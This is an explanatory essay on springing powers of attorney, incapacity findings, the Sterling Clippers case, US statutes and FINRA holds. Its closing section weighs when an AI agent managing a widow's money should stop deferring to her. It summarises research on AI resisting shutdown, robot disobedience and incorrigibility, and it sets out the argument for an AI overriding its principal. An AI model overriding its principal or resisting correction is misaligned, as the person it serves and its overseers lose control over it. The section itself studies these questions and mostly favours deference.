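Whether a springing power lapses on recovery depends mainly on its wording. The 2006 American Act does not end the power when the principal recovers, so the daughter can still act after the widow's delirium clears unless the document provides otherwise. But the widow also regains her right to give instructions, which her daughter must follow even if nobody has certified the recovery. In practice, the problem is that the bank has a statement that the widow is incapable and nothing to show that she has recovered.

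An English power of attorney over health and welfare avoids the problem, because the daughter's authority over a decision ends when her mother can make it again. This works very well for delirium but less well for a bank account, because a bank cannot check every day whether the mother or the daughter has authority.

Under the redrafted power, Thomas's statement lasts 12 months, which is sensible for dementia but much too long for delirium. The widow could require the doctor to estimate how long the incapacity will last and have the statement expire then, or after 12 months if that is sooner. For delirium after pneumonia, the statement might last three weeks. If she was still confused then, Thomas would need a new medical opinion. The burden of proof would therefore fall on whoever wants the daughter's authority to continue, and the widow would not have to prove that she is well.

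She may also want control back before the statement expires. If revoking a power is an isolated decision, as Hedley thought making one was, she could probably revoke hers on a good morning. But if her capacity still comes and goes, pausing her daughter's authority would serve her better than revoking it, because after revoking it she might be unable to pay an urgent bill that evening and have no agent to pay it for her. Under the redraft, however, she can get a pause only if Thomas or Ruth agrees in writing that she can manage again.

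## Who may declare incapacity, and what happens when the principal objects

If the widow believes she has recovered but neither Thomas nor Ruth agrees, she can try to revoke her daughter's power. But the bank has Thomas's statement that she is incapable, and may doubt that she has the capacity to revoke anything. Somebody has to decide whose judgment prevails and what her daughter may do in the meantime. A dispute of this kind decided who could sell the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team.

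### Donald Sterling and the Clippers

Donald Sterling and his wife Rochelle set up a family trust in 1998 and managed its property as trustees. Under the trust's terms, described in the California Court of Appeal's *Sterling v. Sterling* (2015), a trustee lost the position if two licensed physicians examined him and certified in writing that he was incapacitated. Both physicians had to assess capacity as a regular part of their work, and neither could be related to any trustee or beneficiary.

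The trust owned the Clippers and about $2.5 billion of real estate. In April 2014 a recording of Donald making racist remarks became public. The National Basketball Association (NBA) banned him for life and planned to remove him as an owner and auction the team. Events then moved quickly:

- May 19: The neurologist Meril Sue Platzer examined Donald.
- May 22: Donald signed a letter authorising Rochelle to negotiate a sale.
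- May 28: He agreed to an offer of $2 billion from Steve Ballmer, a former head of Microsoft, and told Rochelle, "Wow, you really did a good job."
- May 29: Rochelle signed a binding agreement with Ballmer. Donald refused to sign it and promised to sue, so she removed him as trustee.
- June 9: Donald revoked the trust.
- June 11: Rochelle asked the probate court to confirm his removal and the sale.
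- August 12: Ballmer bought the team, with the court's approval after an eight-day hearing in July.

Platzer had asked Donald to spell "world" backwards, and he could not. He subtracted 7 from 100 but could not subtract another 7 from 93. She testified that a brain scan indicated Alzheimer's disease, which she thought had begun at least three years earlier, and probably five. The second doctor, geriatric psychiatrist James Spar, found test results consistent with early Alzheimer's or another brain disease. He concluded that Donald was "substantially unable to manage his finances and resist fraud and undue influence".

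Eric Widera adds on GeriPal, a blog about geriatrics and palliative care, that Donald scored 23 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and did poorly on Trails B, a test of executive functioning. Sessums and colleagues found that a Mini-Mental score like his does not help determine whether someone can consent to treatment. But running a property business is harder than consenting to treatment, and the poor Trails B result seems more relevant to it.

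Under California law, neither a score nor a diagnosis was enough. Section 810 of the state's Probate Code presumes that everyone has capacity, and section 811 sets out what a person who disputes this has to show:

- a deficit in at least one of four areas: alertness and attention, information processing, thought processes, or control of mood;
- a correlation between that deficit and the decision or act in question;
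- that the deficit significantly impairs the person's ability to understand and appreciate the consequences of that type of act.

A court may also consider how frequent, severe and long the periods of impairment are. The appeal court quoted an earlier judgment that called the required connection a "causal link". The English Court of Appeal required a similar connection in ZX's case.

The court found the link by looking at what a trustee of this trust had to do. Donald was responsible for the Clippers, about 150 apartment buildings and $480 million of debt. Poor recall, errors of judgement and weak resistance to fraud would all affect that work. Because the act in question was serving as trustee, the court didn't have to decide whether Donald understood the sale of the team, and he could have lost his say in the sale even if he understood it well.

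### Whether he had to know what the examinations were for

Donald's expert witness, Jeffrey Cummings, testified that the doctors should have told Donald the purpose of the assessment. The probate court found no credible evidence that doctors have a professional duty to warn patients about the possible legal consequences of an examination. It also accepted evidence that a warning could make a patient tense and so affect the results. The appeal court held that Donald had forfeited his challenge by ignoring such findings, and that it would have failed anyway.

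This ruling was based on the evidence in one case and does not establish that doctors may always withhold the purpose of an assessment. The worry about tension is reasonable, but withholding the purpose can also distort the result. If the widow doesn't know that she could lose control of her money after an appointment, she has no particular reason to bring her hearing aid, ask for a morning slot or call a lawyer first.

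### A sale that nobody could undo

Ballmer offered $400 million more than the next bidder. Rochelle's investment banker had valued the team at $1 billion to $1.3 billion and doubted that anyone else would match Ballmer. The team's interim chief executive feared a "death spiral" if Donald stayed, in which sponsors, the coach, players and fans would leave one after another.

The probate court therefore used section 1310(b) of the Probate Code, which lets a court prevent injury or loss by telling a trustee to act as if no appeal were pending. Whatever the trustee then does is valid even if the appeal succeeds. Donald warned that his appeal would be "hollow" if the sale went ahead, but the appeal court refused to pause the sale. By the time that court ruled against him, Ballmer had owned the team for 15 months.

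California courts reserve section 1310(b) for cases of imminent loss, and the evidence of such a loss was strong. But the high price does not show that Donald lacked capacity. A capable owner may turn down an extra $400 million, and Donald's own lawyers said he "never sells any property". If so, his refusal was in character, although he had authorised the sale in writing a week earlier.

Donald's removal also fits den Hartogh's observation that doctors seldom test the capacity of patients who agree with them. Platzer examined Donald three days before Donald authorised the sale, but Rochelle removed him only after he refused to sign.

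Donald alleged that Rochelle had a secret plan to remove him, but the court rejected the allegation for lack of credible evidence. The judgment does not record who arranged the examinations. Nothing in the clause the court quotes would have stopped Rochelle from choosing both doctors, even though their certificates would leave her in sole control. Barring relatives from signing a certificate gives limited protection if the person who benefits can choose who signs.

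Levitan and Nelson (2014) report in *The Donald Sterling Case Provides Valuable Trustee Incapacity Insights* that, according to Donald's lawyer, the couple had amended the trust in December 2013 to remove a provision that let Donald bring in his own experts to contest a finding of incapacity. By taking part, Rochelle implicitly accepted that he was capable of amending the trust. Levitan and Nelson reply that a person may be able to amend a trust but unable to make financial decisions. Even so, if Platzer was right about the dates, Donald already had Alzheimer's when he gave up his main protection against a mistaken certificate.

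He may also have been capable of revoking the trust. Widera thinks California probably applies the same standard to revoking a trust as to making a will, which is lower than the standard for serving as a trustee. The court did not need to settle this, because a trustee keeps the power to wind up a revoked trust, and the court held that winding up could include the sale.

Donald got a hearing before the sale, but the trust did not guarantee him one. According to Levitan and Nelson, the contract with Ballmer required either Donald's signature or a final court order. The judge wondered aloud why the parties were in court, since Rochelle had followed the trust's procedure. A neighbour buying the widow's house might not ask for a court order, and the widow would then have to start the lawsuit herself, perhaps after the sale.

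### The 2023 health-care Act

The Uniform Law Commission wrote an objection procedure into its 2023 model Act on health-care decisions. Suppose the widow is in hospital with an infected leg, her doctors recommend surgery, and her daughter is her health-care agent. Sections 4 to 6 and 18 of the Act then work as follows:

1. A physician or psychologist examines the widow in her present condition. States may also allow physician assistants, advanced practice nurses and social workers with the right training to do this. An old examination will not do, and neither will someone else's.
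2. If the examiner finds that she lacks capacity, they sign a record giving their opinion of the cause, nature, extent and probable duration. Her daughter's authority begins.
3. Staff tell the widow and her daughter about the finding as soon as they reasonably can.
4. The widow may object aloud, in writing or by any act that makes her objection clear. The law then presumes again that she has capacity, and her daughter's authority stops.
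5. Her daughter's authority resumes if a second qualified professional, who is not a relative or partner of the first, confirms the finding.
6. The widow, her daughter, the hospital or anyone else with an interest in her welfare may go to court, which must appoint a lawyer or a guardian ad litem (someone who represents her best interests) for her. The model text suggests a hearing within seven days and a ruling within seven more. The court can find incapacity only on "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than "more likely than not".
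7. The finding stops counting once the condition behind it has gone or a professional responsible for her care has good cause to think she has capacity. If her infection clears and the delirium goes with it, anyone who still doubts her capacity needs a new finding.

The rule on objections has two exceptions. If the widow needs a prompt decision to avoid imminent death or serious harm, her objection does not restore the presumption. If she is asking for life-sustaining treatment, a second professional's opinion is not enough to let anyone withhold or withdraw it. That requires a court finding, unless she drops her objection.

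The Act also allows a patient to give her agent access to her medical records from the day of the appointment, even though the agent's power to make decisions starts later. This avoids the deadlock over records that can hold up a springing power.

Donald's threat to sue would probably have counted as an objection under rules like these. It might not have helped him for long, because two doctors had already found him incapable and section 5 does not require the second finding to come after the objection. He would have gained the right to be told promptly of each finding, and a court would have applied a higher standard of proof.

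Section 5 also does not specify who chooses the second professional, or what happens if the two professionals disagree. The second could be a colleague on the same ward who has read the first one's notes. If the second disagrees, the hospital could keep asking others until one confirmed the original finding.

A patient's objection can limit her agent's authority even when she lacks capacity. Section 18 bars an agent from placing her in a nursing home for more than 100 days if she objects, unless her directive specifically allows it. Under the official comment's narrower reading, the agent could override her if she is terminally ill or has no other reasonable place to live.

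The Act lets states offer the opposite arrangement for mental health care, in which a patient agrees in advance that she cannot revoke her directive during a psychiatric event she has described. Two adult witnesses must be physically present and attest that she understood what she was doing. This resembles the Dutch agreements on compulsory treatment, but it limits only revocation. The arrangement is not among the exceptions in section 5, so she can apparently still object to the finding that she lacks capacity.

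### State versions and New York's rule

Few states have adopted the Act. BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024) records that Delaware's governor signed that state's version on September 30, 2024. Utah was the second state to adopt it, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025), and its law took effect on January 1, 2026. Oklahoma adopted a modified version in May 2026, according to the same blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026). In March 2026 the Hawaii Senate Committee on Judiciary (2026) was considering a bill to adopt the Act.

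The Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* keeps the model Act's objection procedure almost word for word. It requires the court to appoint a lawyer for a patient who has none, but replaces the seven-day limits with "as soon as possible". The Utah Code's *Powers of agent and default surrogate* (2025) makes a bigger change by letting a principal start her agent's power to make decisions on the day of the appointment. The model Act allows that only for access to information. A Utah patient who does this keeps the right to decide for herself while she has capacity, but her agent no longer needs a finding of incapacity before acting, so there may be no finding for her to object to.

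New York gives an objection more force. Under the statute that FindLaw reproduces, the practitioner in charge of the patient's care decides whether the patient lacks capacity. If the patient objects to that finding, or to any decision her agent makes, her objection prevails unless a court finds that she lacks capacity. A second clinician's opinion is not enough to override it. Before following the agent's later decisions, the practitioner must confirm in writing that the patient still lacks capacity. The agent's authority stops when she recovers and resumes if she loses capacity again.

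The choice between the two rules depends on how often assessors are wrong and who is likely to object. If a team as accurate as the majority in the Lausanne study assessed 1,000 hospital patients, it would correctly find 204 incapable and wrongly find another 42 incapable. Suppose all 42 capable patients object, but only 68 of the 204 incapable patients do, because many are unconscious or content to let someone else decide. Suppose also that the second assessor is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes.

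| Rule | Capable patients whom agents still override | Incapable patients whose objections prevail |
|---|---|---|
| No right to object | 42 | 0 |
| Second finding (2023 Act) | 2 | 15 |
| Patient prevails until a court rules (New York) | 0 | 68 |

Requiring a second finding of incapacity does the least harm over a wide range of cases. On these numbers, New York's rule is better only if a wrongful override does more than about 22 times as much harm as a missed incapacity. Giving the principal no right to object is better only if a missed incapacity does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongful override.

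The Act's two exceptions fit these extremes quite well. When a hospital wants to withdraw life support from a patient who asks to stay on it, wrongly overriding the patient could kill a capable person, so the Act leaves the decision to a court, as New York does. In an emergency, failing to recognize incapacity could be fatal, so the Act lets the agent proceed despite the patient's objection.

The numbers overstate the value of the second finding, because real assessors make some of the same mistakes. They also leave out capable patients who are too tired or intimidated to object, and neither rule helps those patients. Requiring two opinions for everyone, as Wisconsin does, protects them but takes clinicians' time in many cases that nobody disputes.

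### Should the agent be able to make the finding?

The 2023 Act bars an agent and her family from making the finding that gives her authority. New York likewise does not let a clinician who is the patient's agent decide whether the patient has capacity. The 2006 Act on property powers, however, lets the widow name her daughter as the person who can declare her incapable.

The first reason to separate the roles is the conflict of interest. A daughter who would gain control of the widow's money, and perhaps inherit it, has a reason to see confusion in an ordinary mistake. Levitan and Nelson note that courts give less weight to relatives' evidence because of this conflict. An honest daughter may also get it wrong, because she is likely to judge her mother's capacity when they disagree. If someone else must determine incapacity, at least one person who does not benefit has to assess the widow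 before her daughter takes over.

Separation is also easy in a hospital, where another clinician can confirm the finding. It is less practical at home, and Levitan and Nelson report that many lawyers advise against requiring an expert's certificate because one is so hard to get. Some trusts leave the decision to a spouse, children or friends instead.

Relatives may also know more about the widow than an expert who sees her once. If she trusts her daughter's judgement over any doctor's, it seems odd for the law to forbid her to rely on it.

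The 2006 Act's supporters have an even better argument, which is that the law already lets the widow sign an immediate power, with no finding of incapacity. A power that starts when her daughter declares her incapable gives the daughter less freedom to act, because she must first put her reasons, or at least her conclusion, on record. It seems pointless to forbid this arrangement when the law allows the broader one.

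This argument leaves out a declaration's effect on the widow. An immediate power lets her daughter act without taking away the widow's own authority, so the bank will still follow the widow's instructions. A written statement that she is incapable gives the bank a reason to ignore them. By making that statement, the daughter both starts her own authority and makes it harder for her mother to stop her.

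So the widow can reasonably let her daughter sign the statement that starts her authority, but her daughter should not also be the person who decides whether an objection succeeds. The 2006 Act does not require this division, and the widow's redrafted power, which names Thomas, lacks a procedure for objections too. She could add one:

> I may object to any finding that I cannot manage my property, in any words or by any act that makes my objection clear. If I object, my daughter may pay my regular bills, but may not sell, invest or give away anything until a physician or licensed psychologist who did not give the first opinion has examined me and confirmed in writing that I cannot manage my property. Ruth will choose that person and tell me beforehand what the examination is for.

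The exception for regular bills matters because the second examination may take weeks to arrange, and the principal should not lose electricity because of an objection. Letting Ruth choose addresses the weakness in the Sterlings' clause. The last few words settle in advance the question on which Donald lost in court.

Levitan and Nelson describe another device used in some trusts. Anyone with an interest in the trust may ask a trustee for a certificate of capacity, and a trustee who does not provide one in time is treated as having resigned. They suggest limiting requests to one a year to prevent harassment. This keeps relatives away from the medical records, but the trustee has to prove her own capacity. A widow who didn't respond because she was grieving would lose control even if she still had capacity.

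### Temporary holds

The objection clause limits what the daughter can do, but the widow can still send her savings to a fraudster before the second examination. Briefly delaying one payment may protect her better than transferring authority to the daughter.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, allows such delays under Rule 2165. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. According to FINRA's *Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* (2022), a firm may hold a payment or securities transaction if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer, has tried to, or will. The firm must start an internal review at once. Within two business days it must also explain the hold to everyone authorised to use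 the account and to the customer's "trusted contact", except anyone it suspects.

The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm may add 10 if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The hold can therefore last up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless a state authority or court ends it sooner or extends it.

The rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the widow has capacity. It also protects against a dishonest agent, because the firm can hold a payment the daughter has ordered and need not warn her if she is the suspect. But it applies only to brokerage accounts, and firms can choose not to use it. The trusted contact, who might be Thomas, has no authority over the account. In a 2024 survey cited in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), only 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact.

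The formula for weighing the two errors shows why a delay needs less evidence than a takeover. Let *p* now be the probability that someone is exploiting the widow. Suppose a fraudulent payment would do 8 units of harm (*M*), and permanently refusing a genuine one would also do 8 (*W*). The firm should refuse only if *p* is above 8/16, or 0.5. If delaying a genuine payment for three weeks would do 1 unit of harm, and the delay would still give the firm time to stop a fraud, the threshold for delaying is 1/9, or about 0.11.

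Delay can do more harm in other cases. A three-week hold on the Clippers sale might have cost the Sterlings hundreds of millions of dollars, and the widow could lose her room if her care-home deposit were held. The harm also grows with time, which is the main issue in FINRA's current proposals. On August 13, 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that oversees it, to approve a maximum hold of 145 business days. The proposal would add three 30-day extensions for when government authorities need longer to investigate. A new rule would also let firms delay suspicious payments by customers of any age for up to 10 business days. FINRA's *Notices* listed no adoption of either change by the end of November, so the 55-day limit appears to stand.

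Firms told FINRA that adult protective services often do not finish investigating within 55 days, and sometimes do not answer at all. In March, Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, objected to "months-long freezes" on customers who have done nothing wrong, InvestmentNews reports in *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, wants the rules to state more clearly that firms have a duty to step in when they suspect fraud.

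The two complaints are compatible, since a firm could be required to act quickly but allowed to act alone only for a short time. A hold of 145 business days would keep a capable woman of 65 from her money for nearly seven months, longer than many people wait for a court, without a doctor examining her or a judge hearing her objection.

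## When an AI agent should stop deferring: the competing arguments

A brokerage firm that suspects fraud can hold one of the widow's payments without deciding whether she has capacity. An AI agent could do much more than that. Suppose the widow uses one that reads her post, pays her bills and moves money between her accounts. She has mild dementia, but nobody has certified that she is incapable. One morning she tells the agent to send $9,000 to a man who says he works in her bank's fraud department, and the agent estimates that she probably doesn't understand what she is doing. It could follow any of four policies:

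- Keep deferring to her until a doctor, another human determiner or a court declares her incapable.
- Act on its own reading of her interests whenever it estimates that this would serve her better.
- Respond in steps, by asking her about the payment, delaying it, alerting someone she has named or declining to send it, but never take over her affairs.
- Take over only when a trigger that she set in advance has occurred.

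### Why an uncertain agent defers

The formal work on this began with the more basic problem of how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the machine uncertain about what its goal should be.

In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If she always knows whether the action would be good for her and chooses accordingly, waiting is never worse than acting at once, because she stops only the bad actions. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or hurt her, even if it is highly confident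 of one outcome.

The advantage of asking can be very small, though. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant considering an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. By the assistant's estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 units to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 90% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

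Neth points out that the assistant might mishear Alice. On these figures, if it confuses yes and no just 2% of the time, asking is worth about 39.7, and the assistant does better by booking without asking her. Neth also doubts that every AI agent would choose to learn what Alice prefers, because one designed to be cautious about worst cases may avoid information that could mislead it.

The widow's agent can hear her answer but is unsure whether it still reflects her interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider this problem, using the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the problem is the child's limited reasoning. This focus on reasoning is close to the functional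 approach to capacity.

For people who make mistakes, they derive a formula, assuming that the robot's beliefs about the action follow a bell curve. For an action that the robot expects to help, it amounts to:

incentive to wait = (variance of the robot's belief × responsiveness of her answers) − (size of the benefit it expects × chance that she stops it)

The variance measures how unsure the agent is. Responsiveness measures how much more likely the widow is to approve an action as it gets better for her. If she would now approve any payment a caller asked for, whether it helped or ruined her, responsiveness is zero and the agent has nothing to gain by asking her. An agent with no doubts also has nothing to gain by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

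The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both what else the agent can learn and how well it judges its own uncertainty. The widow's agent can read years of her letters and bank statements, so it relies on her answers much less than the hotel assistant relies on Alice's.

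### The case for acting on the agent's own estimate

A few months later, much of the same group made the case for disobedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). The paper studied a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders and then does whatever it thinks she would prefer. If its model of her is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that carries out every order. Its advantage is eventually larger when her orders are worse, although it learns her preferences more slowly from bad orders.

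The widow's agent also sees every payment as it happens, at any hour, while a doctor might see her for twenty minutes. Clinicians often miss incapacity, and a certificate that arrives next month won't bring back the $9,000. If the agent really can predict better than she can what will happen to her money, deferring to her means helping a thief take it.

But the theorem would justify too much disobedience. Milli and colleagues show that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Nobody is, so the theorem gives the agent a reason to disobey everyone some of the time. It doesn't treat people who lack capacity differently, or account for the law's rule that a capable person may make an unwise decision.

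### A simplified model

A simple numerical example illustrates when the agent would switch from deferring to acting. Suppose the agent proposes to move the widow's savings from her local bank to an online account that pays more interest. It estimates a 75% chance that the move would make her better off by 8 units, and a 25% chance that it would leave her worse off by 8 because she would miss the branch and the clerk who knows her. The expected gain *G* is then 0.75 × 8 = 6, and the expected loss *L* is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

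Let *r* be the probability that she judges a proposal correctly, and assume it is the same for good and bad proposals. If the agent acts alone, its action is worth *G* − *L*, or 4. If it defers, she approves a good proposal with probability *r* and a bad one with probability 1 − *r*, so deferring is worth *rG* − (1 − *r*)*L*.

| Chance that she judges correctly (*r*) | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring |
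|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 2.8 |

Deferring is better than acting when *r* / (1 − *r*) is greater than *G* / *L*. Here *G* / *L* is 3, so the agent should defer if *r* is above 0.75, which is also the agent's own chance of being right about the move. Under this rule, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, the agent should defer if she is more likely to be right than it is.

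The model's *r* measures whether she reaches the best result, which is the outcome approach to capacity that English law rejects. A healthy man of forty who is hopeless with money might have an *r* of 0.6, and the model would let an agent run his savings against his wishes.

The model also gives no value to her making the decision herself, and the arithmetic cannot determine what that value should be. If making the decision is worth 2 units to her whatever she decides, deferring is worth 2 more in every row of the table, and the value of *r* at which the agent should switch drops to 0.5. If it is worth more than 6 units, the agent should never act without her.

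*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) raises a deeper objection to sums of this kind. Measuring a person's whole life on one scale assumes that any part of it may be traded for any other. London and Heidari argue that people have a claim to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life. Help must also enable people to pursue projects that matter to them, and an intervention that only corrects a deficit can be unjustified paternalism, even if it is well meant.

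On that view, stopping the payment to the caller is much easier to defend than moving the savings. Losing $9,000 could leave the widow short of money for heating and would not further any of her plans. Moving her savings to earn a higher interest rate might correct a deficit in her finances, but she may have no project that needs the extra money, and she may go to the bank partly for companionship.

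### When the agent mistakes disagreement for incapacity

Even someone who accepts the model can't use it to justify an agent's decision to stop deferring, because the agent has to estimate *r*, *G* and *L* itself, and it is the party that would gain control. Nobody can measure these numbers, which was also a problem with the rule for weighing wrongful override against missed incapacity.

Suppose the widow is right about her own interests 90% of the time and the agent is right 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 decisions, they will agree on about 700, with both right on 675 and both wrong on 25. They will disagree on the other 300, and she will be right on 225 of those.

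If the agent treats its own view as the correct answer, it will conclude that she is right only 70% of the time, although most of the mistakes it counts against her are its own. Because 70% is below the 75% threshold, it takes over, and the average value of each decision falls from 5.2 to 4.

An agent that knew it was right only 75% of the time could correct for this and calculate from the same 700 agreements that *r* is 0.9. But an overconfident agent that believes it is right 95% of the time will estimate her reliability at about 72%. The reliability it requires of her before deferring also rises to 95%, because it expects its proposals to succeed more often.

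Milli and colleagues found this problem in simulations. Their simulated person chose among ten actions and cared about ten features of each. When the robot's model left out some of those features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. In the widow's case, a missing feature might be her gratitude to the neighbour who drove her to hospital. Selling him the house at a discount would look like confusion to an agent whose model left out that gratitude.

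They also suggest a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and records which ones the model would have had it refuse. If there are more than a few, it should assume the model is wrong and keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

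The widow could use a longer version of this test. If she starts using the agent while she is well, it can record for a year how often it would have decided differently, without acting on those disagreements. If it disagreed with 30% of her decisions when she was healthy, the same rate after her diagnosis is almost no evidence that anything has changed. A jump from 5% to 30% is a reason to find out what has changed. The cause could be her memory, but it could also be a new friendship or a new religion, so someone should talk to her, and the jump alone should not be grounds for moving her money.

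### Waiting for a human finding

If an agent's errors can hide the very evidence that it is wrong, it seems safer to make it obey whatever it believes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives the clearest argument for this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game.)

Carey imagines that programmers have a 10% chance of making a sign error that causes the system to count a particular harm as a benefit. In half of those cases the harm is real and the human loses 50 units. This happens 5% of the time, so her average loss is 2.5 units, which is more than the 2 units she could gain at most. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty system treats it as certain that continuing is good for her and ignores the order. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to shut down when told to, she gains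 0.9 units on average. This protection fails if the system can avoid receiving the order.

Carey argues that obedience should depend on one small piece of code that people can check, rather than on the system's whole picture of human values. For the widow's agent, the equivalent would be a rule to follow her instructions until it receives a finding of incapacity from a named human or a court.

Under this policy, someone other than the agent decides whether a person has lost capacity. The policy also limits how far a mistake can spread. If a daughter misjudges her mother, one woman loses control of her money. If 100,000 capable people use the same AI agent and it wrongly judges 1% of them incapable, 1,000 people lose control, perhaps on the same day. A second copy of the agent would probably confirm each finding.

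If Thomas signs his statement that the widow can't manage her property, authority passes to her daughter, not to the agent, and the agent should start taking instructions from the daughter. So under this policy the agent never acts on its own judgment of the widow's interests.

The drawback is that incapacity may be missed, since a finding may come late or never. An obedient AI agent also makes the gap between losing capacity and a finding more dangerous than it used to be. When a confused woman had to go to the bank and fill in a form, a clerk might have asked her questions, but her agent can send the $9,000 while she is still on the phone.

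### What agency law adds

Lawyers have long dealt with people who act for others with little supervision. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies that experience to software, using the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Kolt asks whether the agent must keep coming back for the user's consent and, if so, when and how often. The common law's definition of agency suggests it should, because an agent acts subject to the principal's control. But Kolt warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

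Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They would treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and let engineers decide how to avoid them, rather than make software follow rules written for humans. They think software may even be easier to monitor than a person.

One of their tools is the application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that a company's computers accept from other programs. The widow's bank could use its API to refuse any payment over $1,000 to a new recipient unless she confirms it by another route. Even an agent completely convinced that it should move her savings would then be unable to do it. This protection is sturdier than Carey's hard-coded rule because it sits outside the agent. It limits wrongful override but can't detect incapacity.

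Desai and Riedl also find that computer scientists have largely left the duty of loyalty out of their work on aligning AI with human values. This matters for takeovers because the company behind an AI agent, like an heir, might gain from a finding of incapacity, for instance if it earns a commission on the accounts the agent moves people's savings into.

Statutes leave an AI agent little room to take over in its own right. The 2023 Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act allows only an individual to serve as agent, so a hospital could not accept the software's consent to surgery in place of the daughter's. The 2006 Act on property powers also allows corporations to serve, so the widow could perhaps name a company that runs AI agents. The company would then owe her an agent's duties under the Act and would use the software as a tool.

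Most people who use an AI agent have probably signed only the provider's terms of service, not a durable power of attorney. If a court treated that arrangement as an ordinary agency, the old rule that incapacity ends the agent's authority would apply. An agent that correctly concluded that the widow had lost capacity would then have a reason to stop acting for her rather than to take over.

### Asking, delaying, alerting and declining

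Stopping is often enough to protect the widow. When she tells the agent to send the $9,000, it can first ask something like how she knows the caller works for her bank, and explain in two sentences how this kind of fraud works. If she still wants to pay, it can wait until the next day and meanwhile tell Thomas, if she has named him as the person to contact. If she insists again, it can decline to send the money and tell her so. It has not decided that she lacks capacity, and she can still make the payment herself at the bank.

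In the simplified model, asking and explaining are valuable because they can raise *r*. Suppose she has a 70% chance of judging the savings proposal correctly when the agent describes it in financial jargon. Deferring is then worth 3.6, less than the 4 from acting alone. If a plain explanation raises her chance to 85%, deferring is worth 4.8. An agent that calculated *r* from her first answer would have taken over when she only needed a clearer explanation. Similarly, under the Mental Capacity Act, a person can't be treated as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps to help them have failed.

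An agent won't always choose to explain first and then defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the human and the assistant each know things that the other doesn't, and gives an example in which the assistant waits less when the human is better informed. Designers who want an agent to explain and then defer will therefore have to require it.

Like a brokerage hold, the steps need less evidence than a takeover. But they aren't harmless, and each does a different kind of damage:

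- Asking can become nagging. If the agent questions every gift to her church, she may stop giving to avoid the conversation.
- Delay can cost her a care-home place or a late fee.
- An alert reveals her private business. She may not want Thomas to know whom she sends money to, even if she was happy for him to check for fraud.
- Declining is close to a takeover if she has no other way to pay. A housebound woman who has forgotten her online password can't go to the bank instead.

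Many small obstacles can take away as much of her control as a certificate would, without any finding she could challenge. So the agent should tell her each time what it is doing and why, keep a record that she and Thomas can read, and stop raising a concern she has already answered. If she says, "He's my nephew, and I know he won't pay it back," she has explained the payment, and the agent should send the money.

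The steps don't help when the widow gives no instructions, for example after a stroke, because the agent then has nothing to question, delay or decline. It can alert Thomas, but if he is on a plane, the gas bill stays unpaid unless she has authorised someone to pay it.

### A trigger set in advance

She could give the authorisation to the agent itself while she is well. Like a springing power, this rests on her consent, and she can choose what evidence will count, which decisions it will cover and when it will lapse. She might write:

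> If a regular bill is due and I have not answered you for three days, pay it, up to $400 a month in total. If a payment of more than $1,000 would go to someone I have never paid before, hold it for two days, ask me about it, and tell Thomas the amount. If Thomas sends you his signed statement that I cannot manage my property, take instructions about my money from my daughter. You may never sell or give away anything on your own decision. If I tell you to stop doing something, stop, and let Thomas know. Changes to these instructions take effect after one week. If my mental state worries you, tell Thomas, but do nothing else on the basis of your own opinion of it.

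The first two sentences depend on events that anyone can verify, such as a due date, three days of silence and a new recipient. They work equally well if she is in hospital with a broken hip but can still think clearly. Because nobody has to judge her capacity, they would also meet the UN disability committee's objection to using incapacity as a trigger.

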